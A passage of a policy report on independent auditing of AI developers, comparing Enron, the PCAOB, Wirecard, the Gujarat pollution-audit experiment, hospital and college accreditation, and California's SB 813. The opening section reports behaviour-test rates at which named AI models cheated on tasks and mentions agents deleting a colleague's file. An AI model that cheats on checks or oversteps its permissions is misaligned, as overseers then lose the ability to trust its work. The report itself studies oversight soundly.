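| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 80.0% | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) to 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 83.3% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google | C | C | 76.7% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
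| xAI | F | D | Did not sign | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic leads the index, but OpenAI leads the other two ratings. The difference on the White House promises is one answer out of 30, so it means very little. The difference on cheating is larger, though Anthropic's rates are also low. Google's framework earned a C and xAI's a D, yet one of Google's models cheated more often than xAI's.

These results are compatible because frameworks and behaviour tests cover different things. A framework describes how a company intends to handle dangerous abilities, and may not address whether an agent deletes a colleague's file. Even a framework that covered cheating would affect behaviour only if staff followed it and their training methods worked. A company might also train a very well-behaved model but have no plan for what to do if its tests reveal a serious danger.

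Testing a model's behaviour is the better way to assess ordinary failures, because testers can provoke them many times and count them. It is less useful for assessing the risk of catastrophes, which depend on rare situations and people's decisions. No test of a public model could reveal that a company's leaders can overrule its safety staff, or that employees have been using a more powerful model for months. Gray Swan measures released models, while the institute has to trust what companies tell it about unreleased ones.

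## Company accounts and factory pollution: who pays and supervises the auditor

Outside checks of AI developers are too new to show whether an auditor can stay honest while the audited company pays it. Two older fields offer better evidence. American companies pay private firms to audit their accounts, and after a wave of frauds Congress kept this arrangement but created a body to supervise the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the effects on both the audits and the pollution.

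### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from. Enron treated the partnerships as separate businesses, so their debts did not appear in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts every year. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy that December.

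Andersen knew about some of the danger. In February 2001, its staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), an Andersen accountant wrote afterwards that they had discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from a partnership. They decided to keep Enron, judging that they could manage the risks and that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it from consulting and other work outside the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

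The staff may have honestly believed that the risks were manageable, so the meeting does not prove that they made their decision because of the fees. But the fees gave them a strong incentive to see the risks that way, and nobody outside the firm reviewed the decision. The profession mostly policed itself at the time, with accounting firms checking each other's work.

Staff at Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed documents about the company after learning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, was questioning Enron. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. Andersen then surrendered its licences, and its rivals bought most of its business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction too late to save the firm. The prosecution punished Andersen for destroying documents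 rather than for poor audits, and it left large companies a choice of only four big audit firms. A supervisor able to impose milder penalties could have acted much earlier.

### What Congress changed

Under the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, companies still pay their auditors, but an auditor may not also sell its client bookkeeping, valuations, legal services, internal audits or the design of financial computer systems. The auditor may give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance.

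The partners who lead and review an audit must leave the account after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely, because Congress only ordered a study of whether companies should have to change firms. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

Congress also moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, which must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Enron's managers benefited from a compliant auditor while its shareholders lost their money, so it makes sense to give the decision to people who represent shareholders. However, these directors still get much of their information from managers, and Enron's own audit committee did not prevent its collapse.

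Managers must report every year on whether the company's internal controls over its accounts work, and at larger companies the auditor must give a separate opinion. The auditor should report a serious weakness even if nobody has stolen anything. For example, one employee might be able to both add a supplier to the payment system and approve payments to it.

The largest change was the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Brundage and colleagues took as the model for their proposed supervisor of AI auditors. It is a nonprofit corporation outside the government with five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified accountants. Firms must register with the board before they can audit a public company. Most of its money comes from a yearly fee on listed companies, set in proportion to their market value. Companies therefore pay for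 the supervision as well as the audits, but no company can withhold the fee because it dislikes what the inspectors found.

### How the board inspects and punishes auditors

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. It picks most of these audits because they look risky and the rest at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

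Inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which the firm must keep for seven years. Suppose an auditor tested a company's sales using a list from the company's own software. An inspector would ask how the auditor knew the list was complete. If nobody had checked, the auditor lacked enough evidence to approve the accounts, even if every sale was real. The board calls this a Part I.A deficiency, and the share of inspected audits with at least one is the usual measure of a firm's performance. PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in 3 of 64 Deloitte audits, but cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

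The audit firm sees a draft of the PCAOB's report and has 30 days to challenge it. If it disagrees with the final version, it can ask the SEC to review the findings before they are published. The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In March 2026, it published such criticisms of one firm that had not fixed the problems in time. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn about a serious weakness that existed when it signed the contract.

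For worse conduct, the board can demand testimony and documents, fine a firm, bar individuals from the work or cancel a firm's registration. Under the 2002 text, it can fine a firm up to $2 million per violation, or up to $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent. Disciplinary hearings are normally closed, and an appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty unless the SEC decides otherwise. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

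### A suspicious improvement

The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, using Ho and Flook's figures.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that, across all types of firm, the board found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 and nearly half the year before. These rates are probably higher than the rates for all of a firm's audits because the board looks for risky ones, but they still suggest that inspectors have found plenty to correct.

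EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical. On the earlier trend, the Big Four would have had a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the actual figure. The board published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one. It also approved the four reports on dates spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had persuaded it to remove findings.

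According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, there is about a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the Big Four's improvement. This rules out luck if the board selected audits in the same way both years, but selecting easier audits could have produced the same result. The board still finds faults in many audits. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that it criticised 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025. It could still have been lenient towards the four largest firms, which have the most political influence. The law keeps challenges to draft reports secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became less strict.

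The board's political position makes the doubt harder to dismiss. Only Congress can dissolve the board, and the House of Representatives passed a provision to do so in 2025, but the Senate removed it. The board keeps its legal powers, but the SEC appoints its members, approves its rules and budget, and can reduce its penalties. The 2002 Act let the SEC remove members only for good cause, until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the members, cut the budget and required the board to reduce its staff.

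The new board has proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Congress protected the board well from the accounting firms, whose money it does not depend on, but much less well from a government that wants less regulation.

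### Do inspections improve audits?

Deficiency rates cannot settle this question, because the board produces them and gets the credit when they fall. Better evidence comes from countries where the board could not inspect auditors. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must register with the board, but for years China and several European countries did not let it inspect those auditors on their territory.

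Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that inspections began at different times for different auditors. They found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, as we would expect if investors trusted the figures more.

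Neither study counts frauds directly, and countries that admit inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. But the studies use different methods, and neither relies on the board's own grades, so inspections probably improve audits even though the client still pays the auditor.

### What supervision missed at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Auditors usually check a bank balance by asking the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had failed to do this for accounts supposedly holding large sums in Singapore, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

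Germany had a public body that supervised auditors, a panel that reviewed company accounts and a financial regulator, BaFin, but none of them uncovered the fraud at Wirecard in time. After journalists reported suspicious transactions in 2019, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of the reporters. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG to carry out a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the business in question, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, later refused to approve the 2019 accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

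A supervisor that samples an audit firm's work will miss most of the firm's clients in any year. Even if it picks the right audit, its inspectors usually read the auditor's files and do not contact the client's bank. They could notice a missing bank confirmation, but a convincing forgery might fool both them and the auditor. KPMG did better at Wirecard because it went back to the underlying evidence.

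### The Gujarat experiment

Inspectors in Gujarat checked pollution auditors' work by repeating their measurements instead of reading their files. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator.

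The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and renewed their certificates every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three consecutive years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But few people checked the auditors' work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

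The sample was all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
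- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system and found the audits inaccurate. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

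Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from recruiting better auditors. Auditors under the new system were still not perfectly honest, since their particle readings clustered below the limit more than the engineers' did.

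### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. This is more than the legal limit of 30 because the worst factories were so far above it.

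Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories cut their pollution but still exceeded the limits. A few extremely polluted factories under the old system enlarge the average effect. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they think those readings were genuine.

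The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than 50%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor and little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

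### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one alone. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the effect came from no longer having factories pay their auditors, and how much came from random assignment, better pay or the repeated measurements. It does not prove that companies should not pay their auditors.

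Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning more for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else might have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that repeat visits also mattered, since auditors under the old system became more accurate when engineers had recently rechecked one of their factories.

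Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. With higher pay alone, auditors would probably have just kept the extra money. Rechecks alone would have left factories free to look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would have achieved little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. This reasoning is persuasive, but it does not show which changes to choose if a reformer can make only one or two.

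The experiment also leaves open who should pay auditors in the long run, because money raised for the study supplied the central fund. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, so the benefits could be much smaller than estimated and still exceed the costs.

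Evidence from bond ratings also suggests that who pays affects the result. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. But American company accounts suggest that an audit can still be reliable when the client pays for it. Large accounting firms have valuable reputations and face inspections, while Gujarat's auditors competed mainly on price and the regulator barely read their reports. It seems most likely that the old payment system makes auditors lenient when nobody rechecks their work, and that supervision can remove part of the problem.

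### Conditions that both repairs needed

Both systems needed a standard that a second person could apply. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer could repeat the measurement at the same chimney with the same equipment. Accounting leaves more to judgement. Two accountants can usually agree on whether anyone confirmed a bank balance, but they find it harder to agree on estimates, such as the value of a newly acquired business. Ho and Flook report that inadequate testing of estimates was among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton.

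The people who rechecked auditors' work needed skills, access and independence from the auditors. Gujarat used colleges that were not allowed to audit the factories in the sample, so they did not compete with the auditors for those clients. The PCAOB can pay salaries comparable to those in private firms, and it can demand an auditor's working papers. This power would be of little use unless auditors had to keep their papers.

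Auditors also had to face a penalty for being wrong. In the second year in Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate. An American audit firm can lose the right to audit public companies, although this threat is less credible against a Big Four firm because its clients would have only three other firms of similar size to turn to.

Finally, the company needed a reason to act on an accurate report. The Gujarat regulator's harshest penalties gave the dirtiest factories a reason to clean up, but other factories changed little because the regulator was lenient towards smaller violations. American investors can sell their shares or sue after a bad audit report, so managers have a reason to fix the problem even if the SEC does nothing.

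## Hospitals, colleges and licensed AI verifiers: accreditation shared with government

In the United States, private accreditation can help hospitals and colleges get federal money, which a successful financial audit does not do for companies. A hospital can qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, by passing a private accreditor's inspection. A college needs a private accreditor's approval before its students can get federal grants and loans. In both fields, the federal government, the states and the accreditors share responsibility. California passed a law in 2026 under which the state will approve private bodies that check AI systems, and several other governments are considering similar schemes.

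### Deemed status for hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets health and safety conditions that a hospital must meet before Medicare will pay it. To show that it meets them, a hospital can either let state inspectors visit and report to CMS or pay an accreditor that CMS has approved. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS "deems" it to meet the conditions without a separate state inspection. In the 2015 fiscal year, 89% of hospitals relied on this deemed status.

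CMS (2026) has approved nine accreditors, which inspect more than 9,000 hospitals and other healthcare providers a year. The largest hospital accreditor is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit. The states still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals, and they inspect hospitals that want to rejoin Medicare after being expelled.

CMS approves an accreditor's programme for up to six years, after reviewing its standards, inspection methods, staff and finances. The standards must be at least as strict as Medicare's. For decades CMS had much less power over the Joint Commission, because Congress had written the Commission's hospital accreditation into the Medicare law. Congress removed this special status in 2008, after its audit office, GAO, had recommended giving CMS more authority.

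### What the federal rechecks found

CMS used to test accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals soon after the accreditor's visit. The inspectors looked for faults serious enough to endanger patients or substantially limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care. If they found even one such fault that the accreditor had missed, CMS counted the accreditor's whole inspection as a miss. The share of rechecked inspections that were misses is called the disparity rate.

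In fiscal year 2019, the rate was 42% for hospitals, 45% for psychiatric hospitals and 8% for home health agencies, according to *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (CMS, 2026). The hospital rate was 47% the year before.

The 42% means that the accreditor had missed at least one serious fault at 42 of every 100 rechecked hospitals, not that it had missed 42% of the faults. The measure can also make accreditors look better than they are, because it counts hospitals that had no serious faults to miss. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) analysed an older set of rechecks, in which state inspectors found serious faults at 157 of 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. The Commission had missed them at 123 hospitals, which is 25% of all 500 but 78% of those with serious faults.

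Some of these misses are less alarming than they sound, because most of the faults in GAO's sample concerned buildings, particularly fire safety, rather than treatment. A hospital can also change between two visits, and competent inspectors sometimes disagree about how serious a fault is. Even allowing generously for all this, many hospitals had problems that a paid inspector should have caught.

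CMS suspended these rechecks during the COVID-19 pandemic and has not resumed them. Under a rule that takes effect in June 2027, it will rely on direct observation, in which officials watch an accreditor's team at work. An accreditor that scores badly will have to publish a plan to improve. Direct observation spares the hospital a second inspection and shows whether the accreditor's staff know what to look for, but people tend to work more carefully when a supervisor is watching. The engineers in Gujarat learned how auditors behaved unsupervised because they returned later, unannounced, and repeated the readings.

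The rule's other changes are easier to support. CMS had found accreditors selling advice to the hospitals they inspected, often just before an inspection, and telling hospitals when inspectors would arrive. Some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over safety. The new rule bans accreditors from running practice inspections for a client before its first official inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, according to CMS (2026). Staff with ties to a hospital must stay out of its inspection, and accreditors must use Medicare's own conditions as their minimum standard, but hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) reports an estimated cost of only $2.6 million a year.

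### Are patients safer in accredited hospitals?

In a 2018 study in the BMJ, a medical journal, Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, of which the Joint Commission had accredited 2,847, with 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected. The study covered about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over who were admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery. The researchers adjusted the results for differences between patients and between hospitals.

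| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance, and just one of the two favored accredited hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other accreditors.

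The study compares two kinds of inspection, so it does not show that inspection is useless. Hospitals also choose between the two, and state-inspected hospitals are more often small and rural, which the adjustments may not fully correct for. Still, if private accreditors were much better than state inspectors at making hospitals safe, a study of 4.2 million patients would probably have found a bigger difference. Likewise, accreditors' high miss rates do not seem to have made their hospitals more dangerous than state-inspected ones.

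### Three overseers for each college

A college needs approval from three parties before its students can get federal aid. The US Education Department controls the money, more than $100 billion a year, and checks the college's finances and its handling of aid. A private accreditor judges the quality of the education, mostly by sending staff from other colleges to visit. The state licenses the college and protects its students against fraud.

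The department also decides which accreditors to recognise, much as CMS does for hospitals. But it has less control over what they look for, because Congress has barred it from setting standards for student achievement. Each accreditor decides for itself how many students should graduate or find work. This protects colleges from political control of their teaching, but it also means the department may pay for courses whose quality only the accreditor has examined.

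The collapse of two large for-profit chains shows that a college's three overseers can fail together. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited many campuses of Corinthian Colleges and all of ITT Technical Institute. State and federal authorities sued both chains, accusing Corinthian of inflating the share of its graduates who found jobs, but ACICS left their accreditation in place. Corinthian closed its last campuses in April 2015, leaving about 16,000 students without a college. ITT closed in September 2016 with more than 35,000 students, days after the Department of Education barred it from enrolling new students with federal aid.

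Each overseer had some reason to think another was handling the problem. The department kept paying while ACICS accredited the colleges. ACICS could treat the fraud allegations as a matter for prosecutors, and many states scrutinized accredited colleges less. ACICS also depended on fees from the colleges it approved, so expelling a large chain would have cost it money.

Removing the accreditor took six years. The Education Department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in 2016, which gave about 245 colleges 18 months to find a new accreditor or lose federal aid. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had ignored relevant evidence, and Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored recognition. In 2020 USA Today reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota where its reporters could find no students or teachers. The department withdrew recognition for the last time in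 August 2022. That year it also cancelled $5.8 billion in loans to former Corinthian students and $3.9 billion to former ITT students, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Education Department to take action against accreditors whose diversity requirements it considers unlawful, recognise new accreditors and make it easier for colleges to switch. The following month, the department relaxed its rules on switching. In June 2025, public university systems in Florida and five other southern states announced an accreditor of their own. In January 2026, the department announced a committee to negotiate new accreditation rules.

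More accreditors would make it less disruptive to shut down a bad one, because its colleges could move to another. But colleges that can switch easily can seek out the most lenient accreditor, and states that set up an accreditor for their own universities have a stake in its decisions. The 2025 order shows that a government can use its power over accreditors for purposes that have little to do with whether students learn.

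### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes giving private bodies an even larger role in AI. It develops an idea from their 2020 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark think the usual approaches to regulation have opposite faults. Legislators and officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and cannot update them fast enough. Industry standards bodies have the skill, but they settle questions that voters should decide, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. The public also can't easily check their work. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read 14 international AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

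Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the field would have to hire one. The regulator would work out the methods, which might include written rules, tests or software that monitors the company's systems. The government could also authorise it to impose fines. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator but not, in theory, to a laxer one, because the government would measure each regulator's results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that fell short.

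Hadfield and Clark describe how this might reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose testing justifies "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state attackers produce certain toxins. The experts would reassess the companies often, and might replace the "high confidence" standard with specific measurements as they learned more.

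This case is harder than most of their others. If a private regulator oversaw self-driving cars, the government could compare its clients' accident rate with everyone else's. It could not judge a red-teaming company by counting biological attacks, because a company with poor tests might have a perfect record for years. The experts would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes much of the technical skill that governments are said to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to recruit experts, though fewer than if they regulated every company directly.

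They also acknowledge that the market needs enough customers for each private regulator to have several clients and a real chance of losing them. This is difficult if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. There are more frontier developers than that, but perhaps too few to support many competing regulators. They also warn that governments may neglect to supervise the private regulators. American aviation officials left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and government inspectors had reported weak oversight before two of the planes crashed.

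The proposal has advantages where outcomes can be measured. Officials could supervise five or ten licensed regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that was cheating. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a company would not need a different check in each. But Medicare already supervises a small group of competing private inspectors under detailed government conditions, and they still missed serious faults at 42% of the hospitals that states rechecked.

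### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began as a proposal for a similar but voluntary system. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes what it calls independent verification organisations. Under the first version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. A developer could have asked one of them to certify a model or application, and certification would have protected the developer in some lawsuits.

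The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found many faults in this plan. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one body but could not have changed its plans for checking AI. The bodies would have audited their own independence from the industry. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify.

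The bill stalled in 2025, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined version would follow. By June 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about AI in medicine, banking, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

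The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and it became law on September 9. The table compares three versions of the bill, using the text and history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney general | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
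| What they check | Whether developers take "heightened care" to prevent injury and damage | Compliance with state law, or a higher safety standard | Risks from AI, and the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Effect in a lawsuit | A defence against claims, except for intentional misconduct | No special protection | Evidence that the court can consider |
| How they lose approval | The attorney general can revoke it, for example if a certified model causes significant harm | The commission writes procedures for suspending auditors | The agency writes procedures for suspending or ending approval |

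The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. It must consider verifiers' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. A verifier may charge clients market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency's procedures for removing verifiers must cover ignored standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's honesty or competence.

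These are sensible grounds, but the agency will need a way to discover such failures. State inspectors repeated some of the accreditor's work at hospitals, though the law does not require the agency to repeat any of a verifier's work. Each verifier must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but need not describe what it found at any company. The law also does not specify what happens to a company's audit if its verifier is later removed, a problem similar to the one faced by the 245 colleges with ACICS accreditation.

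California's scheme doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, so its most immediate use may be in Illinois, which will require audits from 2028 but has nobody to approve the auditors. A developer there could cite California's approval as evidence that its auditor was competent.

McNerney had planned SB 813 to work with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to create a register of AI auditors. SB 813 once depended on AB 1405 becoming law, but the final version does not. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed AB 1405, arguing much as critics of the Illinois audit did that AI auditors lacked agreed standards and accountability. But the lack of standards and accountability is a good reason to create a body that approves and disciplines auditors.

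### The dispute over legal protection

Suppose a certified AI agent opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant, releasing gas that injures a worker, who then sues. The developer had received reports of the fault but had been slow to fix it.

Under the first version of SB 813, the certificate would have defeated the claim, because carelessness is not intentional misconduct. The Judiciary Committee pointed out that the certificate would also have protected the business using the AI, even if its managers had noticed the danger and carried on. Before the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to a weaker rule, under which the court would presume that the developer had taken due care unless the worker rebutted this with evidence, such as the ignored reports. Legislators later dropped the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant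 to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Supporters saw protection as a reward for joining a voluntary scheme, since certification is expensive and means showing outsiders things a company would rather keep private. In return, a company would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the bill also argued that legal clarity would help the technology spread, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

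Opponents replied that the legal protection would undo the benefit of certification. Fear of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to keep looking for problems after it is certified, and the Judiciary Committee worried that a protected developer would do only the minimum needed to stay certified. Businesses using its product would have an incentive not to look for dangers at all. Developers would also have a reason to choose a lenient verifier if its certificate gave the same protection in court as a strict one's. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that the protection would have continued even while the attorney general was taking steps to remove the verifier.

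The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so profit from lawsuits, argued that no special rule was needed because courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. A certified company could argue in court that the verifiers' standards were good, and its certificate should help it only if they were.

The case against the complete defence seems very strong. It would have prevented courts from questioning a private body's certificate, even though nobody yet knew whether the verifiers were any good. The presumption is harder to judge. It would have left the worker with a fair chance of winning, and it might have persuaded developers to accept checks they would otherwise refuse. But winning would depend on obtaining the developer's internal records, which is expensive, and many injured people would settle or give up.

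Lawsuits also deter catastrophes less than they deter accidents at a single plant. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Protection from lawsuits would therefore do less to weaken a company's incentive to prevent catastrophes, but it would be a poor reason to relax any other check.

The opponents' simplest answer was to make the checks compulsory, since a company does not need a reward for obeying the law. California did not make them compulsory, and it also removed most of the reward. Developers may still want a verifier's approval to reassure customers or win government contracts. But if a company ignores a warning in an audit report, the report could hurt it in court, as it could under the White House accord. This gives careless developers another reason not to volunteer.

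*California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, supported the original bill's voluntary design. But it warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies follow them. The final law's slow start partly addresses this concern by giving the agency more than a year to consult developers, auditors and safety experts.

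### Similar bills elsewhere

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State approves verifiers, whom developers can choose to hire | Law since September 2026, criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Register of AI auditors | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | A state commission studies a system of verifiers | Signed in April 2026 |
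| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot programme | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
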